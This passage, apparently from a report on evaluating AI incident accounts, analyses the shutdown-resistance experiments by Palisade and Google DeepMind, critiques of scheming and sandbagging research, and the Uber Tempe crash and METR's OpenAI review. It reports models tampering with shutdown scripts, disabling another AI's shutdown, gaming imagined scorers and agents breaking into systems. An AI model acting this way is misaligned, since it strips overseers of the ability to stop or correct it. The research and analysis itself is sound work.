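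If the explanation is right, the most dangerous account to give an AI reviewer is a plausible one with a ready-made conclusion, such as a company's finding that an employee caused the incident. The reviewer may accept it without opening the log. A warning such as "this summary is unverified and may leave things out" could help because it gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt the account, unlike a bare instruction to disregard it. Mock jurors were also better at disregarding evidence when the judge called it unreliable. However, one small model in Shah's test, Gemma, barely reacted to the warning.

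None of these experiments varied the verbs, starting point or omissions in an account of an incident, so they cannot show whether "destroyed" makes an AI reviewer harsher than "deleted". A review team can test its own model. In the invented case of the deleted scans, it could give one copy only the table of logs and messages, and give three other copies the table plus a different account each. It should run each version several times, because a model's answers can vary by chance. If the model's answer about who was responsible changes with the account, the team should give it only the logs and messages.

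## Testing an account of motive: the shutdown experiments and other methods

Anyone who gives a motive for an action is also predicting what would have happened in other circumstances. An AI system that blocked its own shutdown because it wanted to survive should do so again when it has no work left, whereas one that only wanted to finish its work should allow the shutdown. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and researchers at Google DeepMind have both run tests of this kind and drawn different conclusions.

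### Palisade's experiments

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes tests in which Palisade gave each model a set of simple maths problems on a computer that the model controlled with typed commands. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down. The model could let that happen and leave the set unfinished, or tamper with the script that carried out the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

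The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

Some commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that accepted the shutdown could not finish the problems. So Palisade wrote four clearer versions. All four asked models to accept the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and the strictest added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the sabotage but often did not end it. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests even when explicitly told to allow it.

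One of these tests also checked a motive that the models had given. When the instruction to allow the shutdown was in the user's message, models often said they had ignored it to follow the developer's instructions, which OpenAI trains its models to put first. If that was the reason, moving the instruction into the developer's message should have reduced the sabotage, but the sabotage increased. Anyone who had quoted the models' explanation without testing it would probably have reported a false motive.

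Schlatter and colleagues looked for a survival motive by warning models that the computer held "the only copy of you" and that after a shutdown "you will never run again". All the models they tested resisted shutdown substantially more often. But the researchers thought the warning was so unrealistic that the models probably recognised it as fiction. They treated self-preservation as one hypothesis, and the idea that models were playing a part learned from stories as another.

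Some reports were less careful. Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, covered Palisade's first results under the words "Increasingly smart systems really want to preserve themselves". The results showed models avoiding shutdown, a much narrower finding.

### Google DeepMind's rerun

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a rerun of the maths test, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Palisade had not yet shared its code, so the researchers rebuilt the test from its published transcripts. The model had to ask repeatedly for its next task. On the third request, it learned that asking again would trigger a shutdown.

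| What the researchers told Gemini | When the shutdown came | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | During the task | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might come, and it must comply | During the task | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and it should keep asking for the next task | During the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the machine is wiped | During the task | 100% |
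| The original instructions | After it had submitted its answers | 100% |

Each row covers 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the conditions in the last three rows, in tests of 500 runs.

The 7% includes only runs in which Gemini immediately asked for the next task. The researchers counted any other response as non-compliance, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. In many of the other 93% of runs, Gemini tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read a file. A headline that Gemini "resisted shutdown 93% of the time" would therefore suggest far more sabotage than the researchers found. With the plain warning, however, Gemini did try to rename the shutdown script or make it unusable in some runs.

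Gemini's reasoning traces were consistent with it trying to finish its task. In every run where it failed to comply after the plain warning, it wrote that it needed to complete the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those runs, its traces also included doubts about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge.

Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a "survival drive". They saw a risk of accidents, in which a model misreads what its user wants, more than evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda. They did not claim that their wording would always work. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, because

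(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05,

so a model with that rate would still have about one chance in 20 of passing every run.

The successful wording both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep asking for the next task. The second instruction was added because Gemini had sometimes stopped sending commands, mistaking this for the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining the procedure.

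### What the results say about the motive

The two sets of results are easier to compare beside what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | If shutdown clearly has priority | If the task is already finished | If the shutdown would be permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model values its own survival | Some resistance remains | Resistance continues | Resistance rises |
| The model wants to finish the task and is unsure which instruction has priority | Resistance ends | Resistance ends | No change |
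| The model is playing a part suggested by the story | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | Resistance rises |
| **Results** | Ended in Google DeepMind's tests, but remained in some of Palisade's | Ended in Google DeepMind's tests | Rose in Palisade's tests, but not in Google DeepMind's |

The result for finished tasks counts most against a survival motive. Every model complied with shutdown once it had nothing left to do, even though none had been told to give shutdown priority.

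The results on permanent shutdown may not conflict. Google DeepMind's researchers added their threat of replacement to instructions that already produced complete compliance, so a weak preference for survival might not have shown. They accept that both sets of results are consistent with a mild preference. A better test would omit the strict instructions and threaten permanent shutdown after the model has finished its task, when it has no work left to protect. Neither post describes such a test.

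Google DeepMind's researchers also tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their version of the test and found them less effective than their own prompts. This suggests that the groups disagreed partly because small differences in wording had large effects on the models.

A commenter on Schlatter and colleagues' post offered another explanation. Developers train reasoning models on problems that a program can score automatically, and he suspected that the models acted as though a hidden scorer would grade every task. He rewrote the prompt so that a model earned points for allowing the shutdown, and clarified some confusing directions. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini did so once. Adding a line like "you will never run again" raised the count to at most two in 100. He had adjusted the prompt using two of these models, so its success with them is weaker evidence.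 But his explanation fits the later attack on Hugging Face, in which agents went to great lengths to satisfy a scorer they had partly imagined.

### Whether finishing the task counts as self-preservation

Some people who accept Google DeepMind's results still reject the word "ambiguity". They point to *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some steps, such as staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. A system whose only goal is solving maths problems can then have a reason to resist shutdown.

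A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the models had followed this reasoning and that a clear instruction had merely outweighed it. On this view, a developer can forbid one unwanted shortcut in a prompt but can't list every shortcut a more capable system might find.

One of the researchers answered by distinguishing two explanations. A model may resist because the shutdown would stop its current task, or because training has made it preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The first is enough to explain the experimental results, so he no longer counted them as evidence for the second. The commenter replied that the second was the same reasoning applied to more situations, and that he would be surprised if better reasoners didn't apply it more widely.

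They disagree mainly about future systems, and the maths test can't settle that disagreement. For an incident report, the definition of intent by Ward and colleagues is more useful. The models did not interfere with the shutdown when their task was already complete, so avoiding it had been a means to finish the task. Under that definition, a means still counts as intended. "The model kept itself running in order to finish the problems" is therefore a fair summary, while "the model only misunderstood" leaves out that it sometimes disabled a safety control.

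### Later tests

Palisade later tested thirteen models. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With the strictest wording, Grok 4's rate was 2%.

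Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different impression of Grok 4, reporting that stricter prompting raised its resistance to shutdown from 93% to 97%. Both reports could be accurate, since Palisade had already found that an instruction's position mattered, and the figures may come from different positions. But someone who read only one report would get the wrong idea of how reliably instructions work on Grok 4.

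Thorstad argues that these results do little to show that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. The study used one harmless task, one model accounted for most of the persistent resistance, and Google DeepMind's clearer instructions ended the resistance in the cases where they were tested. The evidence for the last point is incomplete because Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model for which clearer instructions had been least effective.

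*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes how Palisade Research moved the test to a robot dog in February 2026. A language model had to patrol a room, and a person could press a large red button to shut the robot down. The model acted to prevent shutdown, for example by changing the code behind the button, in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not end it in simulation. The physical trials show that the behaviour can happen outside a purely virtual test, but ten trials are too few to estimate a rate, since three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

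BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, an account of a one-week replication, ends by asking whether someone could bring the resistance back with Google DeepMind's wording in place, without making the instructions ambiguous again. This is the most important question for the dispute. The account suggests raising the pressure to finish or disguising the shutdown as a system fault.

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models also protected other AI systems. They tested seven models (Toback, *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That*, 2026). Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of another system with which it had a good history.

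Fortune compared this with other work by Google DeepMind, which found that self-preserving sabotage almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. Song, whose team ran the new experiments, replied that the team's prompts contained no such language. If so, pressure to reach a goal can't explain the result. But the researchers had told the model about its friendly history with the other system, which could have suggested a story about loyalty. They could test this by telling the model it has the same history with a database or a printer and seeing whether it protects that too.

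### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues use the shutdown tests as one example in a wider criticism of research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people do not want it to have. They argue that much of this research repeats the mistakes of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers noted impressive moments like this without working out how many would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace instead documented every session with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. The videos showed that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they hoped for. One of his "sentences" was 16 signs long and mostly repeated a request for an orange.

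Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming also rely too much on striking examples and too little on comparisons that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one study of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. This result is consistent with a tendency to hide abilities, but also with simply following instructions.

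They compare the shutdown experiments to a harmless case in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. Its answers may then vary between the two. They consider this formally the same as varying between completing a maths task and allowing a shutdown, though nobody would call the dessert case a threat to humanity.

This is a good test of motive, though a closer version would keep the maths problems and replace the shutdown script with one that deletes the remaining questions. If models tampered with both scripts equally often, they would probably be protecting their task. The behaviour could still be harmful, because a system that disables its off switch to finish a task is difficult to switch off.

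Some of the criticism also does not apply to Palisade, which counted its results, varied the instructions and published its transcripts and code. Publishing these allowed Google DeepMind to check the findings. Researchers can also run the same model a thousand times with one sentence of the instructions changed, which is not possible with a chimpanzee.

Summerfield and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a single example can prove a dangerous behaviour possible. They reply that the example may still be an accident, just as a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of wrong calls would suggest cheating. They also concede that models improve so quickly that researchers sometimes have to publish before running every comparison.

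Their reply to the argument that a capable model is dangerous whatever its motives is less convincing. They say this is a smaller risk because people can tell a compliant model what to do, but the shutdown tests show how hard it is to know in advance which instruction a model will follow.

Another objection is that the stakes are too high to wait for rigorous proof. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the seriousness of a danger should not change how researchers judge the evidence for it. They are right, but this is no reason to delay precautions. A developer who sees a 5% chance that a model committed sabotage can restrict the model without reporting that it sabotaged anything.

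The criticism dates from 2025, when much of the evidence came from invented scenarios. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened one part of it, because hundreds of agents knowingly went outside their task although nobody had written a story to tempt them. But the attack also supports the warning about motives, since the first explanation, that the agents wanted the test answers, was probably wrong about most of them.

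### Checking one report

A reviewer without a laboratory can apply much of this to a single report. The reviewer can start by marking each claim as *observed* if the record contains it, *inferred* if the writer reasons from something in the record, or *asserted* if the report gives no support for it. The following claims come from an invented newspaper report on Palisade's first test.

| Claim | Mark | What the reviewer could check |
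|---|---|---|
| "o3 disabled the shutdown in 79 of 100 tests." | Observed | The transcripts, and what the researchers counted as disabling |
| "It put the maths problems ahead of the shutdown." | Inferred | Whether it complies when the problems are finished |
| "It may have been fighting for its life." | Asserted | Whether the newspaper offers any evidence for this |

The word "may" makes the last claim less certain, but it doesn't supply evidence. A sentence can also need two marks if it combines an observed action with an asserted purpose, as in "The model sabotaged the script to save itself." Readers may accept the purpose because the action happened.

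The reviewer should then examine what came before the behaviour and what it led to. In Palisade's test, the model had received an instruction a few minutes earlier to finish the problems. In the TaskRabbit story, a researcher had suggested the site. The Replit deletion was followed by a successful restore.

A reviewer can test how much of an impression comes from the wording by changing the actor and the verb. "A contractor renamed a file so that he could finish his work" sounds milder than "an AI sabotaged its off switch", though both could describe similar conduct. The milder version isn't necessarily fairer, since a contractor who disabled an emergency stop against orders would also be in trouble. If the reviewer's judgment changes with the wording, they should check the record to see which action took place. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study of AI models playing chess that included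 unexpected moves in its definition of a "hack", although some of those moves could have been bad chess.

Next, the reviewer should write down at least one rival explanation and a result that would count against each explanation. An explanation that fits every possible result can't be tested. If a report claims that a model complied only because it knew it was being tested, the reviewer should ask what the model would have done if it had really wanted to comply.

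The reviewer can then ask whoever has the system for a rerun. The reviewer should decide what counts as resistance before seeing any results, and ask how many set-ups the researchers tried. An alarming result is weaker evidence if it took fifty attempts to produce. If a rerun is impossible, the reviewer should keep the motive marked as inferred or asserted.

### How far to discount a loaded report

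Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system deliberately deceived its user, and a newspaper then reports that "it lied". How much the report should change the reviewer's estimate depends on how readily the newspaper uses that phrase.

Suppose the newspaper would write "it lied" in 90% of deceptive cases, but also in 60% of innocent ones, because it tends to describe errors as lies. By Bayes' rule, the probability of deception is now

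(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.27.

The report should raise the estimate only from 20% to about 27%. A reader who assumes that the newspaper calls just 10% of innocent errors lies would reach

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 0.69.

The two readers saw the same words and started from the same estimate. They differ only in how often they think the newspaper would use those words about an honest mistake. A reviewer can estimate this roughly by checking how many of the "lies" the newspaper reported in earlier stories turned out to be errors. The 60% here is invented, and a real estimate would be uncertain, so it is worth trying several values.

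The same calculation works for accounts that play down intent. If a company would write "the system made an error" in 95% of innocent cases and 80% of deceptive ones, its statement should lower the probability of deception only from 20% to about 17%.

Discounting a newspaper's claim means giving it less weight, not believing the opposite. As long as the newspaper is more likely to write "it lied" about a deceptive system than an innocent one, its report should raise the estimated probability of deception at least slightly.

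A second article that only repeats the first should leave the estimated probability of deception at 27%, since the second newspaper would have copied the story whether or not it was true. A reader who mistook the article for independent evidence of equal strength would go up to 36%, and the more trusting reader, making the same mistake, would go from 69% to 95%. But if someone reran the incident and got a result three times as likely if the system was deceptive as if it was not, the estimate would rise from 27% to about 53%. Reviewers should therefore trace each article back to its source before counting it.

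### Software that looks for biased wording

Software could save reviewers time by marking loaded passages before they read an account. The benchmark *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, October 2026) tested how well six AI models do this with news articles. Two trained people marked 50 articles for nine kinds of passage likely to bias a reader, such as claims that rely on repetition or make an outcome look predictable in hindsight. A third person reviewed the marks and settled disagreements.

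The benchmark uses the F1 score, which falls when a reader misses real cases or marks false ones. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the models' results after they had seen ten marked examples, and how closely the two people agreed.

| Task | AI models | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the kinds of bias in an article (F1) | 0.64–0.69 | 0.745 |
| Naming exactly the right set of kinds | At most 13% of articles | 36% |
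| Finding the passages responsible (F1) | 0.17–0.22 | 0.50 |

The models were almost as good as people at recognising which kinds of bias an article contained, but much worse at finding the biased passages. Reviewers need the passages because a warning that an article "contains negativity bias" gives them nothing to compare with the record.

The models made many errors by relying on superficial signs. On average, they found unfair negative emphasis in 39 articles, while people marked it in only 23 in their final labels. The models also tended to object whenever an article cited an expert. In one article with no marked bias, all six models objected to a factual statement attributed to a public health agency. In an incident review, software like this might flag "the agent deleted 41,000 documents" simply because the news is bad.

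The models made the opposite mistake with hindsight, which they reported in 7.5 articles on average instead of 11. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in fewer than two. This weakness matters for incident reviews because accounts of incidents often include statements such as "the warning signs were obvious". Better instructions might help, since the models received only one-line definitions while the people had a full guide. The test also used only 50 articles, on subjects such as COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, so we can't tell from it how the models would do on engineering reports.

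Fettach and De Bie labelled passages likely to bias a general reader. They did not measure whether the passages biased anyone, and their labels are not evidence of what the writers intended. A flagged passage can also be accurate. The evidence supports the sentence "Cruise misled its regulators", even though it is damaging.

Software of this kind also checks only the words that are present, so it cannot mark a missing fact. The benchmark excludes any bias that could not be tied to a particular stretch of text. The invented maintenance notice about the deleted scans could easily pass such a check, even though it never mentions the agent.

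## How investigations can be organised to limit the influence of framing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The next day, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. But twenty months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react.

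Uber held most of the evidence, so a careful reader could not have worked this out from the news. Someone had to obtain the evidence, check it and publish it.

### What people first heard about the Tempe crash

The police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that the crash would have been difficult to avoid whether the car was driving itself or a person was driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway" (Fortune, 2018). Moir had seen video from the car, but Phoenix New Times notes that her department's investigation had only just begun.

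Police then released a 21.8-second clip that stops just before the impact. According to CBS News, the car's lights did not reach Herzberg until a second or two before the clip ends. The clip also shows the operator, whose job was to supervise the car, looking down for much of it. KQED reported that the operator described the collision as "like a flash", but quoted experts who thought the car's sensors should have detected Herzberg.

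Some early errors made Uber look worse. For example, police gave the speed limit as 35 mph when it was 45 mph, so its car, travelling at 38 mph, seemed to be speeding.

### What investigators found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the road was much easier to see at night than the video suggested, because the camera had recorded less than a person would have seen.

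Four days after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer who was dressed in dark clothes and holding a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away, which is more than nine seconds' travel at 45 mph. The test conditions made the officer easier to see, since the driver was going only 5 mph and knew what to look for. But the NTSB also found that the operator would have had a clear view of Herzberg from 350 feet.

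A rough calculation shows how much room that left. At 45 mph, a car covers 66 feet per second. Police estimated that this one could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car needs about

66 × 1.5 + 66² ÷ (2 × 0.92 × 32.2) ≈ 173 feet

to stop, or half the distance available.

The software had detected Herzberg in time but kept changing its mind about what she was.

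| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Did not place her in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Expected her to stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then expected her to travel along the next lane |
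| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also was not designed to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to make it less severe.

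Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's own emergency braking switched off in automated mode. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash and found that its system would have avoided 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This is useful evidence, but Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and her video service account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The inward-facing camera showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. As with the Replit agent's explanation, investigators needed a separate record to check what she said.

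Uber could have noticed the problem earlier. It had cameras in its cars but rarely reviewed the footage, although it had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy in under a year. A few months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had no safety division or formal safety plan.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

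This statement is also framing. Someone who reads only its first sentence will blame the operator, but the finding that Uber's safety culture was inadequate matters more to anyone designing the next test programme. The criminal cases also focused on the operator. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Why the NTSB could correct the first account

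The NTSB could obtain evidence without Uber's consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigators can subpoena documents and witnesses, copy any relevant record and decide how to test the evidence. A company taking part in the investigation must also give the NTSB the findings of any review it conducts of its own actions after the accident. Cruise, in contrast, could choose when to publish the review it had commissioned.

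The NTSB also publishes facts before it decides on causes. Its investigators write factual reports on separate subjects, such as the *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe car. By May 2018 the agency had reported that the car detected Herzberg and did not slow down, as KQED's *Safety Agency* recounted. More findings came out in November 2019, shortly before the board met to decide on the cause. KPBS (2019) could therefore report that the software had failed to recognise a jaywalking pedestrian before the board had officially decided the cause.

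Publishing in this order lets outsiders check whether a conclusion follows from the facts. Investigators also find it harder to select facts that fit a conclusion they have already reached, though they still choose what to measure.

NTSB reports normally list several causes, so the agency could blame the operator without excusing Uber. The agency does not decide who is liable, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. This should make companies more willing to explain their mistakes, but they still risk criminal charges and damage to their reputations.

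One case cannot show which of these features mattered most. The police chief gave the first account. Outside experts doubted it within days, and the chief's own department ran the visibility test that undermined it. But without Uber's data, nobody could have shown how the software classified Herzberg or how often the operator looked down.

### The limits of the NTSB's approach

The NTSB relies on help from the companies it investigates. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees and handles roughly 2,500 accidents a year. It therefore appoints companies and agencies with relevant expertise as *parties* to an investigation. These parties help gather facts and check the factual reports but do not take part in the analysis. They can propose their own findings, which the NTSB publishes.

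The parties to the NTSB's Tempe investigation were Uber, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transport department. The NTSB criticised both Uber and the department, so the parties did not control its conclusions, but they may still have influenced which facts the investigators looked for.

The NTSB bars people in legal positions and anyone who represents claimants from serving as a party's representatives. This keeps preparations for lawsuits out of the investigation, but it also meant that Herzberg's family had no technical expert working alongside those from Uber and Volvo. The NTSB could not find out what she had been doing in the hours before her death, so it had little information about her side of the story.

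*Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study by Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000), recommended a stronger party process and a fuller statement of causes. According to its abstract, the system usually works well despite "inherent conflicts of interest". The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* describes a proposed alternative of getting more expertise from universities and government laboratories. This may be hard for AI incidents, because few outsiders know how a company's newest model was trained.

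The NTSB also cannot force anyone to act on its findings. Recipients can decline to follow its recommendations, according to a presentation hosted by the National Academies.

### The terms of METR's review at OpenAI

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had none of the NTSB's legal powers when they studied the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited them to investigate, and the two sides agreed on the scope of the review on 29 July 2026.

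| | NTSB at Tempe | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Legal power to demand it | By invitation |
| Time | 20 months to the final report | Six days on site, with a report four weeks after the agreement |
| Questions | Chosen by the NTSB | Seven, agreed with OpenAI |
| The company's safety measures | Included | Excluded |
| The company's influence on the text | Checks the facts and can publish its own proposed findings | Can remove non-public information and comment on drafts |
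| Payment from the company | None | None, but free use of an OpenAI model for analysis |

The agreed dates, 26 June to 13 July, left out the message boards that agents had set up during training in May and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The seven questions covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment, and how far the agents worked together. OpenAI asked for the last question, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

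That question was reasonable, and the answer was useful because many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. But the agreement let the investigators examine one contributing factor, the test, while excluding others, such as OpenAI's safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour. Readers who mistake the report for a complete list of causes will give the test too much weight. Wijk and colleagues reduce this risk by listing the excluded topics.

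OpenAI also influenced which evidence the investigators saw. For their first two visits, it gave them about 285 transcripts selected for signs of intrusion. This selection would tend to miss agents that used the message board but stayed out of the attack. On the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. They were never able to question the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

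OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. In response, the investigators state at the top of their report that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. One marked redaction concerns how the research model was trained and used.

OpenAI's other comments on the draft influenced the report in a less visible way. In response, the investigators corrected errors but also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". These are choices about framing, and readers cannot see the earlier wording. The investigators could have published OpenAI's comments alongside the report, as the NTSB does with proposals from the parties to its investigations.

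### Was a review on these terms worth having?

The Indian Express wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms" and quoted several critics. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the review covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably revealed more about how serious the incident was. His criticism carries extra weight because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators.

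Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, objected to the idea that trade secrets justify limited access. She argued that outside inspectors already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

The investigators also have a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. They took no payment, but they acknowledged that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". An organisation that embarrasses one company may find it harder to get access to others.

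The best argument for accepting the terms is that OpenAI could have refused to let anyone in. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth while the company's own inquiry was still going on. They then contradicted OpenAI about the agents' main motive on the day OpenAI published its report, so the terms did not stop them from disagreeing on an important point. The NTSB's method would have been more thorough, but it would have taken 20 months, and the models would have been long out of date by then.

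Even six days was very little time for the investigation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told The Indian Express that the team's view had changed "in big ways" over those days, and that they only understood how the agents organised themselves on the last day. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back after the first two days, they would have published a less accurate account that had an equal claim to independence.

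A quick review on restricted terms is worth doing if it clearly states what it excludes and someone investigates the rest later. If nobody does, the company gets credit for an independent investigation without having to answer the hardest questions.

METR had proposed a fuller kind of investigation before its report came out, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log every incident in which agents clearly act against their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. METR had already collected 44 such incidents in a report on four companies' models.

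The researchers would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of the training data and retrain a model to see whether its behaviour changed. This could test the claim that OpenAI's rewards had encouraged the agents to break rules.

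METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR's investigators got transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model or examine the training data. The proposal also does not specify what would happen if a company refused.

### What reporting laws require

Laws can guarantee that an authority hears about an incident, but the company involved usually writes the first account. To limit the damage if that account is misleading, the company should be required to separate what it observed from what it thinks was the cause, and to correct the report when it learns more.

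| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Facts kept apart from suspected causes? | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and the most serious disruption | No | An incomplete report can come first and a complete one later |
| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Partly | Regular updates until the incident is resolved, then a final report |
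| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No | The developer may file an amended report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No | Probably similar, since the law follows California's closely |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report harm once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that sincerely blames the user may therefore conclude that it has nothing to report. The article does protect evidence by forbidding the provider, before it informs the authorities, from changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

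The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to the NTSB's order of work. A company's first report covers matters such as the dates, harm and chain of events, while its analysis of the root cause can wait for the final report. This only partly separates facts from analysis, because describing a chain of events requires some judgments about cause.

California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A company can choose where such a statement starts and ends. Cruise's written report, which led to penalties, shows how much a company can leave out even when a rule explicitly calls for details from after the crash.

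California's definition of a reportable incident can also require a judgment about intent. One category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that describes the behaviour as an error may decide that the law does not cover it. It would be safer to make companies report observable events, such as a model disabling a monitor, and leave the question of deception for later.

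It is doubtful that the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. It caused no known injuries, and lawyers could argue about whether agents that try to fool a scorer are deceiving their developer. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that reporting incidents like this one was "still voluntary". His statement doesn't hold for every state's law, but it may well be right about this incident.

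Subramanyam supports two bills that would change this. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. Both were still proposals when The Indian Express described them, shortly after the August reports. Their aims include independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Congress could use a bill like these to give investigators the power to demand evidence, which would change METR's position more than any new reporting form.

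Most readers will not see the reports that companies file. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised summaries instead. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank with the authorities, but it leaves the public to rely on press releases and news stories.

### Titles and uncertainty in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects news stories about AI incidents, so its editors often have to describe an incident before anyone has established the facts. The database defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. It also lists the "alleged" developer, deployer and harmed parties.

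Editors of the AI Incident Database write their own title for each incident instead of adopting a newspaper's headline, and they often include a word such as "reportedly". They group later reports under the same incident, so readers can compare accounts and the editors can revise the entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) argues that some uncertainty is unavoidable and that a database should be designed to handle it.

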